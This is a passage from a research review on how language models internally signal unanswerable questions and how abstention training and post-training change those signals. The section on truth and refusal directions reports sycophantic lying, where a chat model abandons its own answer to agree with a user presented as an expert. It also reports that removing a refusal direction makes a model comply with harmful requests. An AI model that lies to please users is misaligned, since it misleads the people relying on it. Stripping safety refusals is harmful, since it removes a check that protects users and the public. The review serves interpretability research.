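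A probe can do well on SelfAware without detecting answerability. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier using only word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94. The answerable questions come from trivia collections, whereas the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the label largely matches the question's genre.

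If the direction mostly measures how much a question resembles trivia, that could also explain the odd averages in the table. The model may be more willing to say "I don't know" to a question that resembles trivia than to an open philosophical one, which it can discuss at length. It would then abstain more often towards the "answerable" end of the line, as it did for both kinds of question. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't require the model to recognise a question as unanswerable and answer it anyway.

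Wording doesn't fully explain the probes' performance. Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of each activation that word frequencies could predict, and probes on the remainder still reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware in six newer models. Datasets of near-identical pairs give stronger evidence. One contains maths problems edited as little as possible to make them unanswerable, like the payphone problem, and the word-frequency classifier scored 0.24 on it, worse than guessing. Probes beat this classifier by 44 to 72 points of AUROC across the maths datasets and those that ask about a supplied passage.

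A frozen probe also transferred well between datasets with the same reason for abstaining, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between two maths datasets with missing information and 0.77 to 0.90 between two in which a passage lacked the answer. Probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance on the edited maths problems, at 0.46 to 0.57. After the researchers removed the effect of wording, this rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the models have separate signals for missing information and for questions nobody can answer.

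*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also found that a single direction generalised across datasets, and that steering along it made the model abstain. Its method chose among candidate directions by how well they steered the model, which may help avoid directions that only track wording.

Even probes for missing information do not always transfer. When users supplied the details of a task over several turns, probes fitted on single questions scored at or below chance in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested. Kamiński and colleagues also used a probe to replace the model's answer with a fixed abstention whenever it flagged a question. On single questions, this did better than leaving the model alone but worse than a one-line prompt asking it to abstain when unsure. At least in these models, prompting makes better use of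 the available information than an external probe does.

All these signals concern questions that lack a determinate answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) studied facts that a model may or may not recall, and looked for "hidden knowledge", facts that a model encodes but does not express. For each question, it collected 1,000 answers from the model and trained a linear classifier to recognise correct ones from the activations. In extreme cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model almost never produced it. So a model that fails to name DuBridge's field may still hold information that would pick out "physics" from a list, with or without abstention training.

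### Videos with missing evidence

Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, show a similar gap under better-controlled conditions. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to build 1,404 matched pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable item. In half the pairs, the video changes, such as when a wall hides a collision or the clip stops before a tumbling die comes to rest. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question changes, such as by asking about a ball of a colour that never appears.

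When the prompt did not mention abstention, the 16 models abstained on between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable items. Adding one sentence that told them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient increased abstention substantially. With a low reasoning budget, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its abstention rate from 21.9% to 88.9% on videos with a hidden outcome, but only from 3.5% to 7.4% on the answerable versions.

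These figures imply that d′ rose from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the added sentence apparently both lowered the threshold and tied abstention more closely to the evidence. The weights were the same under both prompts, so a large improvement in abstention doesn't require training a new ability into the model.

Probing needs access to a model's activations, so Pramono and colleagues used three open models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of item reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer, but this proves little because the paired videos look different. They therefore trained each probe on one kind of item and tested it on another. Across 12 such combinations, the probes' AUROC on the Qwen model ranged from 0.57 to 0.91.

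Even these probes might detect only when the model was about to abstain. To check, the researchers removed from both the training and test data every unanswerable item on which the model had abstained. This left the unanswerable items it had answered as if the evidence were there, and their answerable twins. For the Qwen model, the average AUROC for each type of transfer fell by no more than 0.03. For Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the averages fell by 0.06 to 0.11 but stayed well above chance. Two individual combinations, one in the Qwen model and one in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, were at chance.

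This test is less demanding than it seems for the videos with missing evidence, because the Qwen model had abstained on fewer than a fifth of them, so the restriction removed few. The false-premise questions about chaotic scenes are a harder test, because the model had abstained on 63% of them. Probes trained on videos with hidden outcomes reached 0.913 on all of these questions and 0.866 after the restriction. Because the signal transfers from hidden outcomes to false premises, it is unlikely to depend on the picture or the wording alone.

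The scores are still somewhat inflated because each comes from the best layer for that combination, chosen after seeing the test results, and the Qwen model has 37 sets of activations to choose from. In two of the transfers from faulty questions to hidden outcomes, the second layer scored best, which seems very early for a judgement about whether evidence is sufficient.

Steering experiments suggest that the prompt helps determine whether a model's internal signal of unanswerability leads it to abstain. Pramono and colleagues steered answerable items towards "unanswerable", using a direction computed from another kind of item. The same direction raised the Qwen model's abstention rate from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt and from 11% to 54% under the prompt that permits "I don't know". The directions computed under the two kinds of prompt were nearly identical, with cosines of 0.94 to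 0.97.

For the Qwen model, then, permission to abstain appears to change how the signal affects the reply but not the signal itself. Fine-tuning that had the same effect would count as a readout change. The pattern was weaker in Gemma and did not hold in LLaVA, where steering raised abstention to about 50% under either prompt.

### Facts before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into a chat model, usually through fine-tuning on example conversations followed by preference or reinforcement training. Comparing the two models shows which internal signals survive post-training, a much broader change than abstention training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, namely the base model, the developer's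 Instruct version and a version with supervised fine-tuning only.

To find where a model handles a fact, they used causal tracing. They gave the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations at every layer and token. Then they gave it a false statement with a different subject, "The city of Seattle is in France". Finally, they ran the false statement again, but replaced the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the true statement. If this moves the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carries information that matters for the verdict. The score is

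log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)).

Repeating the replacement at every position and averaging over many pairs of statements gives a map of its effects. In both model families, the effects were strongest at the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. Most correlations with the supervised versions were almost as high. The exception was a Mistral model on negated translations, at −0.08, but that model labeled most false statements true, so the method had no reliable true-or-false judgment to trace.

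The maps show where information about a fact is active while the model processes a sentence, not which weights store it, although Du and colleagues call the marked positions storage locations. Du and colleagues also set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. The high correlations therefore mean that the main sites stayed in place, but weaker sites could have changed without affecting the correlations.

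The same replacement can be made between models. Forward patching puts the base model's activations into the post-trained model, and backward patching does the reverse. Du and colleagues found that forward patching almost always shifted the verdict as intended, whereas backward patching often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, but that post-training also adds new ones.

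The asymmetry rules out two simpler accounts. Patching should work in both directions if post-training had left the activations unchanged, and fail in both if it had only rotated them and later layers had adjusted to match. The result is consistent with a post-trained model that can still use the base model's format but now relies partly on information the base model can't use. It doesn't establish what that information is. It could concern the facts themselves or something like the expected form of the answer.

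### Truth directions and refusal directions

Du and colleagues next compared truth directions, each computed as the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. They fitted each direction on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. They also compared safety-refusal directions, computed the same way from harmful and harmless requests. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using either its own direction or the base model's.

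| Test on the Instruct model | Own direction | Base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of truth probe, six datasets | 82–99% | 81–99% |
| Share of the largest possible shift in true/false verdicts from steering | 0.62–0.88 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

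The base model's truth direction works as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction. On statements about cities, its accuracy is 96% in the Instruct model and 81% in the base model. Post-training may have sharpened the signal, or it may have shifted all the activations, which could produce the same gain because these probes use a fixed cut-off.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) supports the finding on truth with four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to move probes between them. Probes for correctness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred in both directions when the data for the map included prompts from the task. A map fitted on general text carried over less well to science questions in base models.

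In the table, the refusal directions of base and post-trained models look very different, with some exceptions. Removing the base model's direction from a small Qwen model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. The supervised version of Llama refused 85% of harmless requests after the researchers added the base direction. Base models also refuse unreliably (the Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests), so a direction computed from their activations may represent harmful content more than a tendency to refuse.

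A direction can also rotate without the model losing the information it encodes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied safety probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned versions, and AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. Newly fitted probes did better than the transferred ones, so the information had become somewhat easier to extract, partly along new directions. Steering with an old direction can therefore fail even though an old probe still works.

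Abstention resembles truth in that it depends on what the model knows, but it is also a way of responding that post-training can teach, as refusal is. We therefore can't infer from the stability of truth directions that a direction controlling abstention would be equally stable.

Du and colleagues also tested whether post-training makes models more confident by altering entropy neurons. These neurons, in the last layer, make the model's next-word probabilities more or less spread out with little effect on their order. In each pair of models, eight to ten of the top ten entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training, which is evidence against this explanation. However, the researchers compared only the neurons' weights, so earlier layers could still be activating the same neurons differently.

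### When the user is wrong

Truth directions look less stable when a model makes the statements under social pressure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on plain statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

The researchers first asked a model a multiple-choice science question and took its answer as its belief. They then asked again, this time including a short biography describing the user as an expert and the answer the user preferred. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest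 replies just by detecting agreement.

Probes trained on plain statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions for plain falsehoods and for sycophantic lies were also less similar after post-training. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the size of the effect depends partly on how one fits the probe.

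Post-training didn't erase the signal. Probes trained on sycophantic examples detected such examples well in the chat model, and a probe trained on every kind of statement together did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions of varying generality, some shared across many subjects and others specific to one. A probe trained on a narrow set of statements can mix general and specific directions, and then fail on other kinds of statements even though a general direction exists.

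Whether two directions count as similar depends partly on the measure. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including thousands along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probe directions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of statement, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine, such as the one Du and colleagues found between refusal directions, is thus weak evidence unless a test of transfer or steering supports it.

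A direction that works for every kind of statement may also have little to do with how the model answers. On factual questions, steering the 8-billion-parameter chat model along most subject-specific directions increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering it along the general direction reduced that preference. The effects were small, but they are a reason not to assume that the most widely applicable probe best measures what the model believes.

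### Reconciling the two results

Du and colleagues applied a probe trained on a base model to its post-trained version, using the same kind of statement. Ying and colleagues stayed within one model and applied a probe trained on plain statements to answers given under pressure. The two results are compatible because the direction for plain facts can stay the same while the direction for sycophantic lies moves away from it.

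*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points to a possible cause. It compared the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) of the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers, but it amplified those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. Du and colleagues would not have seen this change because they used plain statements, which contain no such opinion.

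Part of the difference may come from the test itself. In a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (A)", "I" is meant to be the user, and the model's reply is meant to come from someone else. Models learn this convention largely in post-training, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* avoided these pronouns in its comparison. A base model may process the sentence as ordinary text about a question, and its activations would then differ from a chat model's even if both represented truth in the same way. Wording alone can have a large effect. In some layers, the instruction to judge correctness that Poulis and colleagues tested turned truth directions for simple facts by almost 90 degrees.

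Some of the answers that Ying and colleagues count as lies may be changes of mind. The 70-billion-parameter model switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, and switched less often when it had been more confident. A person who deferred to an expert only when unsure would show the same pattern without lying. The researchers kept only examples where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5 or, alternatively, only those where that answer was correct. Neither filter excludes cases where the model was fairly confident and then changed its mind. If chat models give more weight to what users tell them, a truth probe should indeed find fewer signs of falsehood in their replies.

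A probe's stability on plain statements doesn't show that it is stable on a model's own answers. After abstention training, a truth direction might still separate true from false sentences about cities even if the signal that accompanies failed recall has changed. A study of abstention training therefore needs to probe the model on questions it might decline.

### Many changes at once

These comparisons between base and chat models can't show whether abstention training caused a difference. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, refuse harmful requests and give replies that people like. It may include some examples of admitting ignorance, but developers rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders usually can't check. Any part of this training could have sharpened a signal of doubt. A signal that stayed the same is also hard to interpret, because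 the examples of abstention may have been too few to affect it, or other training may have cancelled their effect.

The supervised versions that Du and colleagues tested only partly separate these influences. Other developers trained the supervised Llama model separately from the same base as the Instruct model, using different data, so a difference between the two could come from the data as well as the training method. To isolate the effect of abstention training, researchers need to train two copies of the same model, changing only whether the data or reward favours abstention.

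## Probes compared before and after abstention training

Researchers have rarely measured the same model's internals before and after abstention training. Li and Gu come closest to the ideal comparison because the two versions of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differ only by ten updates on the payphone problem.

Their method is a form of self-distillation. The student and the teacher start with the same weights, so the student can learn only how the same model behaves when its prompt permits abstention. At each token of the student's response, the loss is

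Σ π(v) log(π(v) / τ(v)),

where π(v) and τ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is large where the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely, such as the start of an invented rate for the first sixteen minutes. Li and Gu average the loss over each response so that long chains of thought don't dominate the updates.

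The test set had 744 new problems, 340 solvable and 404 unanswerable. The table also includes copies of the model trained with the same loss on larger sets of problems. d′ and the criterion are calculated from the two abstention rates.

| Version of the model | Overall accuracy | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on solvable | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 66.9% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
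| Untrained, with the teacher's prompt | 81.9% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 82.8% | 76.7% | 0.9% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 86.0% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.6% | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The criterion falls from row to row while d′ stays near 3, which is the pattern a threshold change would produce. Even before training, this model abstained almost only on problems where it should have, but too rarely. Llama 3.1's abstentions on SelfAware, by contrast, didn't track answerability.

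This interpretation is weakened by uncertainty in the untrained model's d′. The model abstained on none of the 340 solvable problems, so the estimate relies on a standard correction that counts zero abstentions as half of one. If the model's true abstention rate on these problems was 0.9%, it would have produced no abstentions about one time in 20, and its d′ would have been only 2.3. In that case, training could have improved the readout as well.

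### What the training problem has to contain

Li and Gu also tested whether ten updates towards a cautious teacher would make a model more cautious regardless of the training problem. They trained another copy on a solvable version of the payphone problem, which restores the sentence giving the opening rate (25 cents a minute) and is otherwise identical. This copy abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable problems, about the same as the untrained model. The effect of training on the original problem therefore came from the missing rate, rather than the topic or the amount of training.

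Training on two other solvable problems gave mixed results. An algebra problem raised abstention on unanswerable problems only to 50.0%, but a simple sum about picking apples raised it to 60.9%. Li and Gu count both as failures to transfer, yet the 14-point rise from the apple problem is well beyond sampling error on 404 problems. The teacher's prompt may change how the teacher reasons even about solvable problems, and some of that change may carry over. The result could also reflect chance variation between training runs.

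The training problem doesn't need to involve mathematics. Li and Gu wrote five short prompts without numbers, including one that asks which option someone chose under an unstated rule. Training on each prompt separately gave an average overall accuracy of 80.7%. Even training on the request "Please provide a clear and concise answer to a general question", with no question attached, raised overall accuracy to 83.2%.

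A problem helps only if the teacher and the student disagree about it. Li and Gu ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable problems by their loss before training, then trained separate copies of the model on two from the top, two from the middle and two from the bottom. Average accuracy was 83.2% for the top problems, 81.9% for the middle and 67.5% for the bottom.

One of the bottom two problems asks for the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The dataset lists it as unanswerable, but the angles must add up to 180 degrees, so the largest is 90. The teacher had no good reason to abstain, so the problem served as an unintended second test of training on a question with no missing information. Training on it left accuracy at 66.7%.

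### Frozen probes and ignored diagnoses

To see whether training had changed the model's detection of missing premises, Li and Gu set aside 165 problems unrelated to the training and test sets. They fitted linear probes to the untrained model's activations on 81 of these problems, each labeled solvable or unanswerable, and tested the probes on the other 84. They probed at the end of the question and at the end of the chain of thought.

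The probes' AUROC at the end of the chain of thought, averaged over 36 layers, was 0.957 before training and 0.955 after it. The best layer scored 0.973 before and 0.974 after. The result also held on the 66 test problems that form matched solvable and unanswerable pairs, so it doesn't depend on differences in style between datasets.

Li and Gu also measured how often the model gave an unsupported answer to an unanswerable question after its chain of thought had explicitly identified the problem. A second model judged whether the chain of thought had done so by reading it and the question, but not the final answer.

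| Updates | Chains of thought that identify the problem | Of these, still answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 316 of 404 | 135 (42.7%) |
| 2 | 342 of 404 | 52 (15.2%) |
| 5 | 350 of 404 | 30 (8.6%) |
| 10 | 356 of 404 | 16 (4.5%) |

Li and Gu conclude that training left the model's detection of missing premises unchanged and altered only whether the model acted on it. Most of the evidence fits, but the share of problems in which the model diagnosed a missing premise also rose, from 78% to 88%. Roughly four fifths of the improvement came from the model ignoring its diagnoses less often, and the rest came from more frequent diagnosis. The more frequent diagnosis need not mean that the model detects more missing premises, because the loss also covers the tokens in the chain of thought, and training could have made the model write down diagnoses that it previously left out.

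The fall in ignored diagnoses could come from either a threshold change or a readout change, since a lower threshold would also make the model act on its uncertainty more often. The stable probe scores are also consistent with both changes.

### How much the stable probes show

By the end of its chain of thought, the model has usually stated that something is missing. A probe at that point may be detecting this written conclusion rather than the earlier signal that led to it. Each version also apparently wrote its own chain of thought, and on unanswerable problems these were about half as long after training. The scores therefore show that both versions encode the outcome of their reasoning in a similar form. Probing at the end of the question, before the chain of thought begins, would better test whether the model detects that something is missing.

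The high AUROC also leaves little room for improvement. If the signal is normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.957 means the two groups of problems are 2.4 standard deviations apart, and widening that gap by a fifth would raise the AUROC only to 0.98. With 33 solvable and 51 unanswerable test problems, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Testing both versions on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but it could still miss a modest increase in the gap. Frozen probes would also miss any new information that training added along a different direction, and Li and Gu report no refitted probes.

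Their average CKA of 0.990 adds less than it seems to. Suppose training completely erased one principal component of the activations, with variance λ, and left the others alone. CKA would then be

√(1 − λ² / Σλᵢ²),

where the sum covers the variances of all the principal components. If one component dominates, training could erase another with 14% as much variance and CKA would still be 0.990. The frozen probes are much better evidence that the signal survived, because they test the relevant direction.

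Training also lasted only ten updates. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. The learning rate here was 0.00001, so most weights changed by at most about 0.0001 in total. It would be surprising if such small changes had rebuilt the model's representation of missing information, but training with thousands of updates would be more likely to do so.

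Frozen probes can also keep working after other kinds of training, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found for distilled models. Their stability after ten updates is therefore unsurprising, and the size of the change in the model's behaviour is more striking.

Li and Gu ran the probes only on the 4-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, reaching 87.4% accuracy, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. They note that longer training on one problem increases abstention on hard but answerable science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise. They don't expect the method to work on factual errors when neither the activations nor the prompted teacher indicates doubt.

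### Why one problem was enough

Gradients may help explain how one payphone problem could affect answers about history. A gradient shows which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest. Li and Gu computed it for each weight matrix before training and measured its effective rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank is 1 if the whole gradient follows a single pattern. The median across 252 matrices was 1.46, far below the maximum for matrices of this size.

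The cosine similarity between the payphone gradient and the average gradient on unanswerable problems the model had not trained on was 0.81 over all layers and 0.91 over the last twelve. For the solvable twin, it was only 0.52. Training on the payphone problem therefore moves the weights in much the same direction as training on a large set of unanswerable problems would. However, similar gradients are not essential. Across the single-problem runs, this cosine was only weakly related to accuracy, and prompts with no mathematical content worked well even though their gradients were less similar to the average.

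The effective rank describes the gradient before training, not the final change in weights. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, which can raise the rank. If the final change was still close to low-rank, it would mainly have moved activations along a few directions, a kind of change CKA detects poorly.

The payphone gradient had a cosine of 0.05 with the gradient for solving problems correctly and −0.03 with the gradient for safety refusal. Li and Gu use these values to explain why training did so little harm to either ability, but the values rule out little beyond a strong conflict, because unrelated gradients over billions of weights are normally almost at right angles. The model's behaviour is better evidence, since the model refused slightly more harmful requests after training and still refused no harmless ones.

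### Training a model to report its uncertainty

A method closely related to abstention training teaches a model to answer even when it is unsure but to report how unsure it is, so that a user or program can discard the doubtful answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on factual questions to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to do this in two ways.

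One version gives its answer and then states a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it can earn more only by becoming more accurate.

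The other version writes a marker in its reasoning wherever it is unsure. A correct answer scores 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scores −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below 4/7 (about 57%). This threshold is much like the one for abstention, except that the model still has to answer.

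Confidence training greatly improved calibration. On the main test, expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while accuracy barely changed (34.5% to 35.8%). On five question sets combined, calibration error fell less, from 0.408 to 0.119.

Guo and colleagues had the model answer the same questions repeatedly and compared its stated confidence with the share of attempts it got right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every question. Its stated confidence became closer to its accuracy on average, and also better at ranking questions by how often the model answered them correctly.

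Marker training had a different effect. On 1,100 held-out questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 39% to 76%, but the share of correct answers with one also rose, from 8% to 36%. These rates give a d′ of 1.1 both before and after training. The model used the marker much more often, with no sign that it got better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. Accuracy also rose from 30% to 47%, so the wrong answers before and after training were not all to the same questions.

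### When geometry and sensitivity disagree

Guo and colleagues compared the activations of each trained version with the original at the positions where the model reports its uncertainty. Similarity, measured by CKA, stayed close to 1 in every layer at the confidence number but fell progressively in the later layers at the marker. The weights had changed by similar amounts in both versions, and mostly in the same kinds of matrices, so one version had not simply been trained harder than the other. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpened a structure already present in the model, whereas marker training built a new internal state.

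The behavioural results make the change in geometry harder to interpret as a change of belief. The version whose geometry changed became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the version that became better at ranking its answers had almost the same geometry as before. Late layers prepare the next token, so the new state at the marker may largely reflect preparation for outputting an unfamiliar string.

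Confidence training looks more like a change in readout, but the results would be the same if training had sharpened an internal signal with too little variance to affect centered kernel alignment (CKA). Guo and colleagues used probes mainly to decide when the model should look up documents, and did not test a frozen probe on the model as training progressed.

CKA may also have been measured in the wrong place. Guo and colleagues found that replacing the activations at the confidence number hardly changed the output, while replacing those at random points in the reasoning changed it more. They treat this as suggestive because each test altered only one token. But if the model works out its confidence over the whole response, unchanged geometry at the number is weak evidence that the underlying signal stayed the same. The marker version also had supervised training before reinforcement learning,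 which may explain part of its larger change.

More general training can also make a model's later layers favor abstention more without adding information about doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) applied the logit lens to three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning and one with reinforcement learning only. Adding "Unknown" to the available answers made that word more probable in the later layers, mainly in the supervised version. The score for "Unknown" was almost the same on questions where the new option made the model abandon a correct answer as on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

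### Models tuned to abstain and to refuse

The studies so far train models on missing premises or on stated uncertainty. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed three chat models and copies of them trained in both abstention and safety refusal. The abstention stage used CRaFT, a supervised method from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). The safety stage used the FalseReject dataset, which also aims to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

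The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a fictional character, a resident of the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress or the building's management office. The model should abstain on the fictional character, refuse to help find the resident and answer the other two.

For each model, Son and colleagues fitted one probe to separate the abstention prompts from their answerable counterparts and another to separate the unsafe prompts from their harmless counterparts. They also computed the average difference in activations for each contrast and the cosine similarity between these two differences. The table gives values before and after tuning, at the layer where this similarity is highest.

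| Model | Abstention probe accuracy | Safety-refusal probe accuracy | Cosine between the directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% → 96.0% | 81.8% → 83.4% | 0.794 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.2% → 96.2% | 81.6% → 85.8% | 0.789 → 0.750 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.2% → 95.6% | 85.6% → 86.1% | 0.711 → 0.699 |

The abstention probe's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points, which is within sampling error for 426 prompts, but the models' behaviour changed much more. On TriviaQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 20% to 12% in Llama, from 30% to 12% in Qwen and from 20% to 9% in Gemma. The share of correct answers fell by less than one point in Qwen and Gemma but by almost six in Llama.

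The probe results are weak evidence that training changed what the models did but left their knowledge signal alone, because Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts on which all six models, tuned and untuned, already responded as intended. Since the models' behaviour on these prompts didn't change, there was little reason to expect their activations to change. Tuning had its effect on the trivia questions, which the probes did not cover.

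Son and colleagues also refitted the probes for each model, so we can't tell from the table whether the signal stayed stable or rotated. The abstention prompts name invented people and things, while the prompts paired with them name real ones, so a probe could separate the two by detecting unfamiliar names, as it could with the invented cities in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's work.

Son and colleagues' cosines between abstention and safety refusal are far above the average of 0.087 that Du and Hu found for impossible questions. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues' models are about to decline both the abstention prompts and the unsafe ones, so both directions include a general tendency to decline, whereas Du and Hu's models often tried to answer the impossible questions. Son and colleagues also report cosines from the layer with the greatest alignment, which makes their figures higher.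 Li and Gu's near-zero cosine does not contradict these results because it compares changes to weights rather than differences between activations.

The two directions are not interchangeable, however. Probes fitted on safety refusal classified 80 to 86% of the abstention prompts and their twins correctly, but probes fitted on abstention classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. This asymmetry was similar before and after tuning. The cosine between the two directions fell slightly in all three models, which may mean that tuning made the two kinds of declining a little more distinct.

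### Unknown facts

No published study appears to have compared probes before and after training a model to say "I don't know" about facts it can't recall. The results for missing premises may not apply to such facts, because the doubt signal for facts seems much weaker.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured the average log-probability that six Llama and Qwen3 models assigned to the tokens in their own trivia answers. Before any training, this average separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. Under the same normal assumption as before, the two groups of answers are 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.4 in Li and Gu's probes. A before-and-after study on facts would therefore have much more room to detect an improvement in separation.

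They then trained two copies of each model to say "I'm not sure". One copy learned to abstain on questions the original model had got wrong, much as in R-Tuning-R. The other learned to abstain when the original model's log-probability was low, without any information about which answers were correct. When the two copies answered similar shares of the questions, their error rates were statistically indistinguishable in all six models. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 44.5% of its answers wrong, compared with 14.9% after training on correctness and 16.4% after training on log-probability.

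Correctness labels did no better than the model's existing confidence. This is consistent with training that uses a signal the models already had, since one might expect the labels to do better if they had taught the models a new way to detect ignorance. The evidence is indirect, though, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent.

Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all their test questions received wrong answers whose log-probability was too high for their method to flag. Raising the threshold enough to catch these errors would also reject many correct answers. The model's activations may encode uncertainty that the log-probability doesn't reflect, in which case a better readout could help. If they don't, the model would need a new signal or the missing facts.

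Other kinds of fine-tuning can make a model's internal signals about facts harder to read, even when its hallucinations become easier to detect from its outputs. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) examined parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes methods such as LoRA. Hallucination detectors based on a model's outputs improved in almost every setting, while probes refitted to its activations improved in some and got worse in others.

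Training on new facts can apparently erase such a signal. *SEAT* (2025) started with a model whose activations clearly separated questions about familiar and invented facts. After full fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, the separation disappeared, even for a different invented set that the model had never learned, and the model often answered questions it had previously abstained on. *MoRFI* (2026) compared versions of models fine-tuned on known and on unknown facts, and found a consistent shift in sparse-autoencoder features across models. Neither result comes from abstention training, but both are reasons not to assume that the knowledge signal for facts survives fine-tuning as well as Li and Gu's signal for missing premises did.

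Refitted probes can also exaggerate a change. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five models to give wrong answers. Refitted probes then separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC 0.16 to 0.28 higher than in the original models, but the gain may come from traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty. After abstention training, a refitted probe could likewise score higher by detecting that the model is about to say "I don't know". Testing the probe only on questions that the model still answers, as Pramono and colleagues did with their videos, would reduce this risk.

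## Experiments that alter internal signals

Researchers test whether a model uses the signals of doubt that probes detect by changing its activations and checking whether it abstains more or less often. Adding the direction that represents a signal tests whether the signal can cause abstention, and removing it tests whether abstention depends on the signal. Most of these experiments use released chat models, so they show which signals abstention training could use but not what the training changes.

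### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

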